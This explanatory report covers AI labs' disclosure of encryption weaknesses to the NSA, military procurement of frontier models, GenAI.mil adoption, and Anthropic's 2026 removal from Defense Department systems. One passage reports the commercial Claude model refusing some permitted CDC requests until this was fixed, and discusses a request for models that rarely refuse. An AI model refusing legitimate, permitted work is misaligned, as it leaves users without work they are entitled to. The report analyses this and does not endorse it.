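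The NSA signed both statements, though some readers thought the agencies were contradicting each other. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam argued in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that they were "answering different questions". The joint statement addressed whether attackers could break well-built encryption now, while the NSA was also considering adversaries who record encrypted messages today and hope to read them years later. The wording is consistent with both concerns, since a threat can be immediate but narrow, or widespread but years away, without being "immediate and widespread".

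The delay matters so much to the NSA's audience because some of their information must stay secret for decades. An embassy might send a report that has to stay secret for 25 years in 2031, just before it changes to post-quantum cryptography. Anyone who recorded the message could do damage by breaking the old encryption at any time before 2056. A stolen card number would be worthless long before then, so the same discovery can be a serious problem for an intelligence agency but a minor one for a shop.

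Eight technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, publicly backed the advice. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare, confirmed that he had been briefed and called the matter "a big deal", according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Gongora's *Digital security* reports that, when asked what was affected, Prince said people should assume it was anything using RSA or elliptic curves. That would cover most of the public-key cryptography on the internet. But this was advice about what to assume, and Prince had an interest in faster upgrades because Cloudflare sells security services.

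In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses had always existed and were in the underlying mathematics rather than in particular programs. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's papers on lattices, which had caused some confusion by appearing two days before the NSA's warning. Both companies planned to finish moving their systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than originally planned. They did not name the affected methods or say exactly when they had found the weaknesses.

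A weakness in a cipher does not always make it breakable in practice. The best public attacks on a 256-bit elliptic-curve key need about 2^128 steps. If, purely as an illustration, a discovery cut this to 2^100, the attack would need about 270 million times fewer steps. But even if each step took only one computer operation, the attack would need as much computing as 500 of the 2026 frontier training runs in the earlier example. Cryptographers would be right to worry, because further improvements might follow, but bank accounts would not be in immediate danger.

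*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. This account goes further than the joint statement, which does not mention Google or predict that encryption will be broken. VandeHei did not identify his sources.

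### The request to pause the work

VandeHei reported that the government had been discussing the problem privately with the companies since the summer. Accounts differ on what it asked them to do. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The NSA did not immediately respond to AFP's questions. According to heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which draws on the Financial Times, the companies could continue the work, but only in tightly defined teams that coordinated closely with the NSA.

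It is unclear how far the companies complied. AFP thought their joint statement appeared to confirm that they were still running tests, because it included the argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But the companies were citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for that argument, and they did not mention any request from the NSA. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping with new attacks, which could describe a partial pause.

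OpenAI, at least, had already tightened its rules. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff to stop using the company's models on mathematical problems whose solutions could break encryption, according to a report by The Information summarised in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*. He warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". OpenAI let the research continue but limited it to people who needed to know. This closely matches the NSA's request as the Financial Times described it, although Chen may have acted for his own reasons, and OpenAI has not confirmed the message.

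One fear among intelligence officials, VandeHei reported, was that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption itself. A pause would leave less to steal, but it would also delay the discovery of other weaknesses that defenders need to know about, while laboratories abroad carried on. Restricting the work to small teams is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on the companies keeping their secrets as well as an intelligence agency would, and OpenAI's internal message reached a journalist.

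### Did the NSA already know?

The NSA may have learned of the weaknesses from the companies, known about them for years and kept silent, or known only part of what the companies found. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the agency could have behaved in much the same way in each case.

The simplest explanation is that the NSA did not know. VandeHei wrote that the companies' progress "spooked the NSA", and that the agency published its warning sooner than even the companies had expected. Filippo Valsorda, a software developer who works on cryptography, told The Wall Street Journal that such a statement from the NSA was "not business as usual". Hindustan Times carried the Journal's report as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery "new" and "valid". The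 centre is part of GCHQ, which works closely with the NSA, so he was in a good position to know.

None of these statements shows whether the agencies already knew about the weaknesses. The Journal described them as "previously unknown", but the NSA wrote only of "recent discoveries", and a company can recently discover something that an agency found long ago. Whitehouse might have called the discovery new even if GCHQ had secretly known about it, as it once did with public-key cryptography. The British prime minister's office said that Whitehouse's organisation "has been ahead of this risk", according to CNA's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat but risk not immediate*. In context, this probably referred to the organisation's published timetable for changing to post-quantum methods, which runs to 2035, and not to secret knowledge.

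The NSA has kept cryptographic attacks and weaknesses secret before. It did not disclose the attack that IBM's designers had built DES to resist. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers found a suspicious weakness in an official standard for generating random numbers, and secret documents leaked in 2013 appeared to confirm that the NSA had put it there. But that was a backdoor the agency had built for its own use, rather than a mathematical weakness that anyone might discover. People have also suspected the NSA wrongly or without proof. When the government approved the DSA signature method in 1994, supporters of RSA hinted that it contained a backdoor, but nobody found one over the next two decades.

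The NSA's advice has caused suspicion before. In August 2015, after promoting elliptic-curve cryptography for 20 years, the agency suddenly told organisations that had not yet adopted it to consider waiting for post-quantum replacements. The wording and timing puzzled so many people that Koblitz and Menezes (2015) examined the resulting theories in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, including one that the agency had secretly found a better attack on elliptic curves. The cryptographer Matthew Green discussed their paper in *A riddle wrapped in a curve*. In a passage that Threatpost quotes, he wrote that even modest but sustained secret progress on the underlying mathematical problem would put the whole field at risk, because the keys are so short that they leave no room for error.

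If the NSA did have such an attack, it was slow to protect the government from it. In 2016 it introduced a set of approved methods for national security systems that still included RSA and elliptic curves. A 2022 presidential memorandum set 2035 as the target for moving away from vulnerable cryptography, and Stern (2026) still gave that date in conference slides in March 2026. Staying silent for so long would have put American secrets at risk. If a rival had a 5% chance each year of finding the same attack, its chance of finding it within ten years would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The risk would have been lower if the attack worked only on short keys, since the NSA required longer elliptic-curve keys for secret information than most websites use.

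On 22 June 2026 Trump signed an order to speed up the change to post-quantum cryptography. Two days later, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) told agencies how to carry it out. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), the official reason was that quantum computers might eventually decrypt messages that adversaries were already collecting. That explanation is plausible and may be complete. But the order came at about the time that the private talks with the AI companies began, so early news of their results could have influenced it, as could secret knowledge inside the NSA.

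The NSA might have had partial knowledge in several ways. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, and the NSA might have known about one company's finding but not the other's. It might have had a general reason to distrust elliptic curves without having an attack much better than the public ones. Or a few of its codebreakers might have known everything while the colleagues who write security advice knew nothing. The NSA both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, so it has good reason to keep some discoveries from the staff who do the protecting.

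| What the public saw | If the NSA did not know | If it knew and kept silent | If it knew part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of advice to change methods by 2035 | Worry about quantum computers | The same worry, with another reason hidden behind it | General doubts about the old methods |
| A sudden warning in December 2026 | Surprise | Others had found the secret | The companies' results were stronger than its own |
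| A request to pause the research | Fear of theft | Fear of theft and of losing a source of intelligence | Either of these |
| A British official calling the discovery "new" | It was new to everyone | It was new only to the public | Some of it was new |

The warning fits the second explanation well. An agency that alone knows of a weakness has a reason to stay silent, because it can use the weakness to read other countries' messages. Once two companies have found the same weakness and others may follow, silence mainly helps foreign codebreakers. The agency would then tell everyone to upgrade at once, just as it would if it had only just learned of the weakness.

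As an illustration, suppose someone starts with a 50% belief that the NSA did not know, 20% that it knew and 30% that it knew part. They put the chance of the public behaviour in the table at 80% if the NSA did not know, 60% if it knew and 70% if it knew part. Multiplying each belief by its chance gives 0.40, 0.12 and 0.21, which add up to 0.73. Dividing each by that total gives updated beliefs of about 55%, 16% and 29%. All the statements and leaks of early December would have moved this person's beliefs by only a few percentage points.

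Dates could provide better evidence. If classified records showed that the NSA had removed a cryptographic method from its most sensitive systems long before the companies' discoveries, without a good explanation, that would suggest the agency already knew what the companies later found. But the companies are withholding their exact timelines, and the agency's records may stay secret for decades.

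### Why it matters in a field where the state once led

A narrow government lead seemed most likely in codebreaking. If the NSA did not know about the weaknesses, companies' general-purpose models found something important that its specialists had missed. That would also be strong evidence that the government has no secret general-purpose model better than the companies' own, because an agency with such a model would surely have tried it on cryptography first and would probably have found the same weaknesses.

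If the NSA did know about the weaknesses, it had kept a narrow lead into the 2020s, and companies with little history of codebreaking have now caught up with it in one part of its speciality. Its lead would not show that it had better AI, since its mathematicians could have found the weaknesses without AI, as GCHQ's did with public-key cryptography. Two companies made their discoveries separately within a few months, which suggests that any other laboratory with a similar model might soon do the same. The discoveries were not fully independent, because the companies use similar methods, but a capable laboratory in China would share many of those methods too.

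The NSA still has advantages that these events did not test. It intercepts real messages, has decades of experience, and has long kept some of its codebreaking tools secret. Finding a mathematical weakness is also only one part of reading an enemy's messages, which may also require specialised computers or an agent who can steal a key. A company's model could therefore be better at the mathematics while the agency remained much better at reading the messages.

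The government's control over new discoveries has weakened. In the 1970s it needed only IBM's agreement to keep the attack on DES secret. In 2026 the companies chose to report their findings to the NSA, which consulted them about what to tell the public and had to ask them to slow down. The NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, according to VandeHei, so it may hear of the next discovery sooner, though a foreign company that made one would have no reason to report it to the NSA.

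## What the Department of Defense receives under its contracts

A company can have a better model for months before a soldier or analyst can use it. The model first needs a contract, space in an approved data centre, security checks and installation, and much of this work must be repeated for each new version. The public evidence suggests that most military users in 2026 had models no newer than the public's, and often older.

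### How a model reaches a military user

The department can buy a model from its developer or get it inside another supplier's product. It first got Claude through another supplier. In late 2024 Anthropic made Claude available on a platform belonging to Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces. The platform was approved for information up to the secret level, according to Scientific American. By then the first public version of Claude was more than a year and a half old. Anthropic signed its first direct agreement with the department's AI office in July 2025, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which began its lawsuit against the department. The two sides started discussing a version of Claude for GenAI.mil in autumn 2025, but they still disagreed about limits on its use when their relationship broke down in February 2026.

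A supplier that wants to support classified projects directly needs a security clearance for its facilities. Anthropic's took 18 months, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A company goes through this vetting once, so it delays new suppliers much more than new models. A supplier can avoid some of the wait by working through a partner that already has clearance, as Anthropic did with Palantir.

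A cloud company usually hosts the model in a data centre that the government has approved. If that data centre has too few chips, users have to wait or share. The Los Alamos scientists complained in November 2025 about such a lack of computing infrastructure.

The department grades cloud systems by "impact level". Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified information, and Level 6 covers secret information. Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. Software also needs an "authority to operate", a formal approval to run on a particular system. Claude received approval for Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, months after it had reached a secret-level platform through Palantir. The paperwork is slow, so the department is testing AI agents to do some of it. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that people otherwise have to "type out massive pages of documents every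 time" (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

For use on a classified network, the developer gives the department or its main contractor a copy of the model. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and could not change or shut down a model after delivery. This protects the department from a shutdown by the developer, but it also means the developer cannot improve an installed copy remotely.

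Many suppliers also tune their models for military work. Anthropic built its Claude Gov models to handle classified material, important foreign languages and cybersecurity data better than its ordinary Claude models do. Tuning takes time, and the department's data can be hard to get. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained in January 2026 that too much of it was "stranded" in separate programmes and databases, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

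Before a new Claude model goes into use, the cloud provider and the department test it with prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Engineers cannot patch a model's weights as they would ordinary software, so each update means replacing the whole model and testing again. Tuning and testing are the steps most likely to keep the military permanently behind the public, because they must be repeated for every version.

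### What the companies promised in 2025

On 14 July 2025 the CDAO (2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Much of what outsiders know about the terms comes from more than 400 pages of heavily redacted documents that the news site The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, which the site published in September 2026, describes the documents.

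The companies agreed to build prototype tools for fighting, intelligence, logistics and decision-making under two-year contracts. $200 million would easily pay for adapting an existing model, but it would cover only 8–15% of the chip rental for the 2026 frontier training run in the earlier example. The visible terms therefore fit buying customised commercial models much better than building a new frontier model for the military.

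Under the contracts, the four companies would give the department access to their best language models, explain how well these worked and predict where the technology was going. Google would also brief officials on how America's adversaries used AI. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. In return, the department could give the companies test data for military tasks, briefings on its missions and the threats it faced, and its plans for adopting AI.

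The companies also promised "risk forecasting", or predictions of the dangers their next models might pose. According to the contracts, this would help the department "to avoid strategic surprise". That wording is evidence against a secret government lead, since an agency with a better model would have less reason to worry about being surprised by a commercial one. But as with officials' public statements, the people who wrote the contracts might not have known about such a model.

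Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that companies had a conflict of interest when they assessed the risks of their own products, and that she wanted independent assessments instead. The department tests models before using them, but it cannot test a model it has not received. A company may be almost the only source of information about its next model, which makes the conflict of interest harder to avoid.

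The department later expanded the contracts. An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, covered the use of its model on classified networks and provided for company engineers to work alongside military staff. The department could send the engineers to the combatant commands, which run American military operations around the world. They could make the model more useful, though not more capable, by connecting it to the right data and showing people what it can do.

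The amendment also has a "System Oversight" section, which the government blacked out completely. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, which might include something similar.

### The disputed request for fewer refusals

A version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003 describes "Mission Models" that are made for national security work and "have minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026, records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded P00003.

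OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department, and that OpenAI had rejected the phrase before signing. A department spokesperson said the phrase was not in any active contract with OpenAI.

The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer at first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised to send the correct one. The amendment of 27 February has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but the section's text is blacked out.

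The denials may well be true, since officials sometimes release the wrong file. But more importantly, OpenAI itself says the department asked for a model that would rarely refuse. It is not known whether OpenAI agreed to other wording with a similar effect.

Anthropic says that Claude Gov is less likely than the civilian version of Claude to refuse requests about classified documents, military operations or threats. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners helped to fix the problem.

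Fewer refusals can make a large difference to a user. Suppose two versions of a model each succeed at 90% of the tasks they attempt. If the public version refuses 30% of an analyst's requests and the military version refuses 2%, the public version completes 63% of the requests (0.9 × 0.7) and the military version completes 88% (0.9 × 0.98). The analyst might reasonably call the military version far better, although it has no new abilities.

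### The agreements for classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements to put other companies' AI on its classified networks, where Claude had been the only publicly known frontier model. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the startup Reflection. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7 and allow "lawful operational use", a version of the "all lawful purposes" term.

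Not all eight suppliers were providing frontier models. Under Secretary Emil Michael described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies. Some of the eight were still finalising details when the department made its announcement, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The department did not give prices or say when the models would be available.

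Members of Congress could not get the terms either. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator who opposes the administration's military policy, wrote to Hegseth on 6 July to ask for the full text of all eight agreements. She said the department had revealed little more than that the agreements allowed lawful use. She also asked how the department compared the accuracy of different suppliers' models, which matters at least as much to soldiers as the legal terms do.

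Warren questioned why the department had chosen Reflection, which had not publicly released a model. A contract for a model that nobody else can buy would be one sign of private access. However, Michael said that the department wanted some open-source suppliers alongside closed-source ones, to avoid depending on one firm. Reflection is also a young company, and an unfinished model would explain the lack of a public release just as well as a secret model would.

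By September at least some of the new models were working on classified networks. Michael told reporters that users of Maven, Palantir's system for military intelligence and operations, liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael was defending his own decision to change suppliers and gave no test results, but his remarks suggest that the Maven users had received at least one update.

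### GenAI.mil

Most military staff are more likely to use a frontier model on GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform that the department opened to its roughly 3 million military and civilian staff on 9 December 2025. The platform offered only Gemini at first. OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government joined on 31 August 2026. Both are approved for Impact Level 5, so staff can use them with sensitive material but not with classified material. According to a person familiar with OpenAI's service, cited in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), most military work is unclassified, including routine documents in personnel, logistics and contracting.

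GenAI.mil had 80,000 users at launch (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*) and passed a million within about two months (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*). The department counted 1.3 million by May and 1.7 million by July. In late September, its top AI official reported more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

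Constantin described the 1.5 million people in June as daily users, but the department's figures for May and August count everyone who had used the platform since its launch. The actual number of daily users was therefore probably much lower. If the September figure is right, the platform gained at least 300,000 users in less than a month, perhaps because ChatGPT and Grok became available on it.

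Many of the early users can't have used the platform much. In May the department said that its 1.3 million users had sent "tens of millions" of prompts in five months. Even 90 million would be only about 70 each, and an enthusiastic user can send that many in a day or two. It is likely that a small group used the platform constantly and a much larger one tried it a few times.

Opinions of the platform varied. One official told Vincent that staff had to run work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. Some early users liked the platform for writing memos and slides but doubted that it could do much more, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*.

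Another official, also speaking anonymously, said that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer produced as much work as four hours on government systems. This was one person's impression, not a timed test, and the tasks were probably different, since the official presumably did not take sensitive files home. This account is not enough to establish how large the gap is for other staff, or even that the home model was better.

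The official complained that GenAI.mil could not work inside an email inbox, had no API (an interface that lets other software use a model) and could not be used to build AI agents. But the department said that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents by May, and its staff were teaching sailors to build them in July. The official and the department may have meant different things by "agent", since the word can refer to a chatbot with saved instructions or to a much more complex program that can act in other software. If the official was right about the missing email and API connections, a newer model alone would not have closed the gap.

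### The 30-day target

In the AI strategy memorandum of 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth set a target for what he called "AI Model Parity". He told CDAO to get suppliers' latest models to military users within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. He wrote that the department could not work with models "months or years old". He also created a monthly board with the power to waive security and purchasing rules not required by law.

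On GenAI.mil, the department missed this target by a long way for at least two of the main suppliers:

| Model | Public release | Availability on GenAI.mil | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No Grok model before 31 August 2026 | At least 13 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No ChatGPT model before 31 August 2026 | At least a year |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | None, because Claude never joined | Never arrived |

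Grok 4 and GPT-5 came out before Hegseth set the target, so it is fairer to measure the delay from the announcements that their makers' products would join GenAI.mil. Hegseth announced in January 2026 that Grok would be added. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced its own product on 9 February, and OpenAI later planned to launch it in July. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both became available on 31 August, 203 days after OpenAI's announcement and more than seven months after Hegseth's. MeriTalk listed Grok as already on the platform in February, but the department's August launch announcement makes this very unlikely.

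Adding a supplier for the first time should take longer than updating its model later. Gemini would therefore be a better test of the 30-day target, because it has been on GenAI.mil from the start, but the dates its newer versions arrived do not seem to be public. In 2025 CDAO was already offering staff commercial models through Ask Sage, Maven and a data platform called Advana, so some people may have used a new model there long before it reached GenAI.mil.

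The length of the delay matters because companies release new models often. If a company released a new version every three months, a 30-day delay would leave military users one version behind for about a third of the time. With a seven-month delay, they would always be two or three versions behind. The companies' unreleased models would be even further ahead.

Meeting the target would probably require suppliers to share models before releasing them. Suppose tuning takes three weeks, testing three more and final approval two. Done one after another, these steps take 56 days, almost twice the limit. The department could finish on time if it received the model a month early. A few testers would briefly have private access so that the rest of the department could have the model soon after the public did.

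### Is the military's version generations ahead?

Many people believe that the armed forces have much better models than the public. A popular post on Reddit's r/singularity forum, *Anthropic's Custom Claude Model For The Pentagon Is 1-2 Generations Ahead*, argued this shortly after the department broke with Anthropic in February 2026. The poster guessed that the military had something like "Claude Opus 5 or even 5.5", when the newest public version was Opus 4.6.

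The post relied on a CBS interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said that Anthropic had been the first company to make custom models for national security, according to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, but a custom model is not necessarily newer than a public one. He also said that the computation going into models doubled every four months, to explain why AI changes faster than aircraft do. When he said that the technology had "revolutionized" military work, he was repeating what admirals and generals had told him. A model no more capable than the public ones could have impressed them just as much if they had never had one on a classified network before.

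Anthropic's descriptions of Claude Gov suggest that it is an adapted commercial model. In its complaint, Anthropic calls the version for classified networks "custom fine-tuned", which means that engineers trained an existing model a little further. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* presents the models as a response to customers' practical needs and says they went through the same safety testing as other Claude models. In Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025), a person familiar with the models said they could run on top-secret systems, but a fairly ordinary model can also be approved for those systems.

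None of this shows which model Anthropic started from. Engineers can fine-tune an unreleased model as easily as a public one, and the company could not put classified details in a public court filing. However, Anthropic had a reason to stress the value of its work for the department, and a model a generation ahead would have been a strong example.

The Reddit post also argued that a model on a classified network could use all of the available computing power for one customer. This is a fair point, because extra computing power can improve answers by letting a model work on each question for longer. But it doesn't turn a model into its next-generation successor, and the argument depends on the classified data centres having had plenty of spare chips.

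During the dispute, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. The post's best argument was that nobody would do that over a "glorified chatbot". But Claude was then the only such model on the classified networks, and officers had told Amodei that losing it would set them back by six to twelve months or more. A customer that depends on one supplier has good reason to fight to keep the product, even if it is no better than the public version.

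The contracts leave some doubt about whether the department receives models that the public cannot use, because the government blacked out the descriptions of several products it added after July 2025 and the final text about OpenAI's Mission Models. Those passages could describe such models, but they could also describe military tasks, prices or security arrangements, which the government would normally hide too.

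The history of Claude Mythos Preview is better evidence, because it was the next generation of Claude when the post appeared. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, government partners got access only after Anthropic briefed senior officials. The military did not have Mythos in February, unless both sides kept a secret arrangement out of the lawsuit.

The NSA had reportedly started using Mythos by about mid-April, roughly seven weeks before the release of Fable 5. During that time the NSA, like the companies in Project Glasswing, had a better model than the public could buy.

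## Company refusals and the removal of Anthropic's models

A company that builds a frontier model can refuse to sell it to the armed forces, or sell it with conditions. Since 2018, AI companies' objections to military work have narrowed from whole projects to particular uses. In 2026, a disagreement over two such uses led the Department of Defense to remove Anthropic's Claude from its systems. The removal is the best public evidence of how much the armed forces depended on one company's model.

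### From Project Maven to the contracts of 2025

The first well-known refusal started with Google's staff. The Department of Defense had set up Project Maven in 2017. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes the project's purpose as quickly turning enormous volumes of sensor data into usable intelligence. At first the work was mostly software that picked out objects in drone video, and Google supplied some of that software. In spring 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter of protest and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google decided not to renew the contract when it ran out in 2019.

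Google refused the work, but it had no unique model to withhold. Several companies could do image recognition by then, and Google's contribution included help with TensorFlow, software that anyone could download. Other contractors, including Palantir, took over, and the project grew into the Maven Smart System that military analysts use today.

Google then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion military cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles.

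OpenAI's usage policy originally banned "military and warfare" uses. The company deleted that phrase in January 2024 but still told customers not to use its models to develop weapons or hurt people. It said it wanted to allow some national security work, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, a military research agency. By December 2024 it was working with the weapons company Anduril on defences against drones. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance, and two of its leaders argued that democracies should lead in AI. Both companies gave reasons of principle, but they also had rivals keen to win military contracts.

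Later refusals were narrower. In September 2025 Microsoft switched off some cloud and AI services for Unit 8200, an Israeli military unit, after the Guardian reported that it was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The unit had reportedly already moved the data.

| When | Company | What it refused | What the customer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google | Further work on Project Maven | Used other contractors |
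| After late 2022 | OpenAI | Its model, for Unit 8200's direct use | Built its own; the army later bought access through Microsoft |
| 2025 | Microsoft | Some services, because of their use in surveillance | Reportedly moved its data |
| 2026 | Anthropic | Two uses of Claude | Removed Claude and used other companies' models |

### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

Anthropic accepted some military work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in an August 2026 ruling that, by January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the department's suppliers allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. But the policy had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. These limits were purely contractual. A monitoring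 tool in the military version gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores.

The department had used Claude under such limits since 2024. During the talks about GenAI.mil in autumn 2025, it asked Anthropic to remove them and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

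Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Under Secretary Emil Michael from December to early March. Amodei argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. He presented the limits on these two uses as conclusions from Anthropic's testing, not as criticism of the department's operations. Anthropic also had moral reasons, and told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department change suppliers if it wanted to.

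The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he pointed out was illegal, and did not want weapons that operated without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. The department objected to letting a supplier decide these matters. Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond setting the limits.

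Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, while talking to another supplier, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. It is unclear what worried the executive. Before the designation, Amodei assured the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its usage limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is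 essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Department of Defense and some others six months to stop. Hegseth then posted a much broader ban, which barred companies that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

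Anthropic told the court that the measures, if fully enforced, could cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The department's own contract with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million, so most of the potential loss came from Hegseth's wider ban.

The paperwork came after the announcements. On 2 March Michael finished a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war and complaining of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here". The next day the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

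### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of the ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Anthropic had insisted on the first two. But OpenAI also accepted the term "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused.

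The published contract wording is weaker than the red lines. It rules out using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department's directive on such weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and requires senior officials to review some designs, but does not ban the weapons.

OpenAI says its contract locks in today's rules, so later changes in law or policy would not loosen the limits. The published text gives a date for the version of the weapons directive that applies, but not for the versions of the surveillance laws.

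On 2 March the two sides strengthened the wording on surveillance to prohibit the deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data that the government has bought. OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before they could use its services. Because the new wording uses the terms "deliberate" and "intentionally", it still does not rule out analysts picking up information about Americans while looking for something else.

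OpenAI relies more on technical safeguards. It said it would provide the model only through the cloud, run its own safety software and involve staff with security clearances. It argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on board, which this arrangement does not allow. Cloud-only access makes such weapons harder to build, but a weapon with a reliable data link could in principle take instructions from a model in the cloud.

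If OpenAI's description is accurate, the department gave it more control over a working system than Anthropic ever had. That makes it harder to believe the department removed Anthropic mainly because it feared technical interference. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published, but he was writing about a competitor that had just won the business. OpenAI opposed the designation and asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms.

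### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. Judge Rita Lin, in California, heard the challenge to the posts by Trump and Hegseth and to the designation under Section 3252, a procurement law that Congress passed in 2010. The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) heard the challenge to the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

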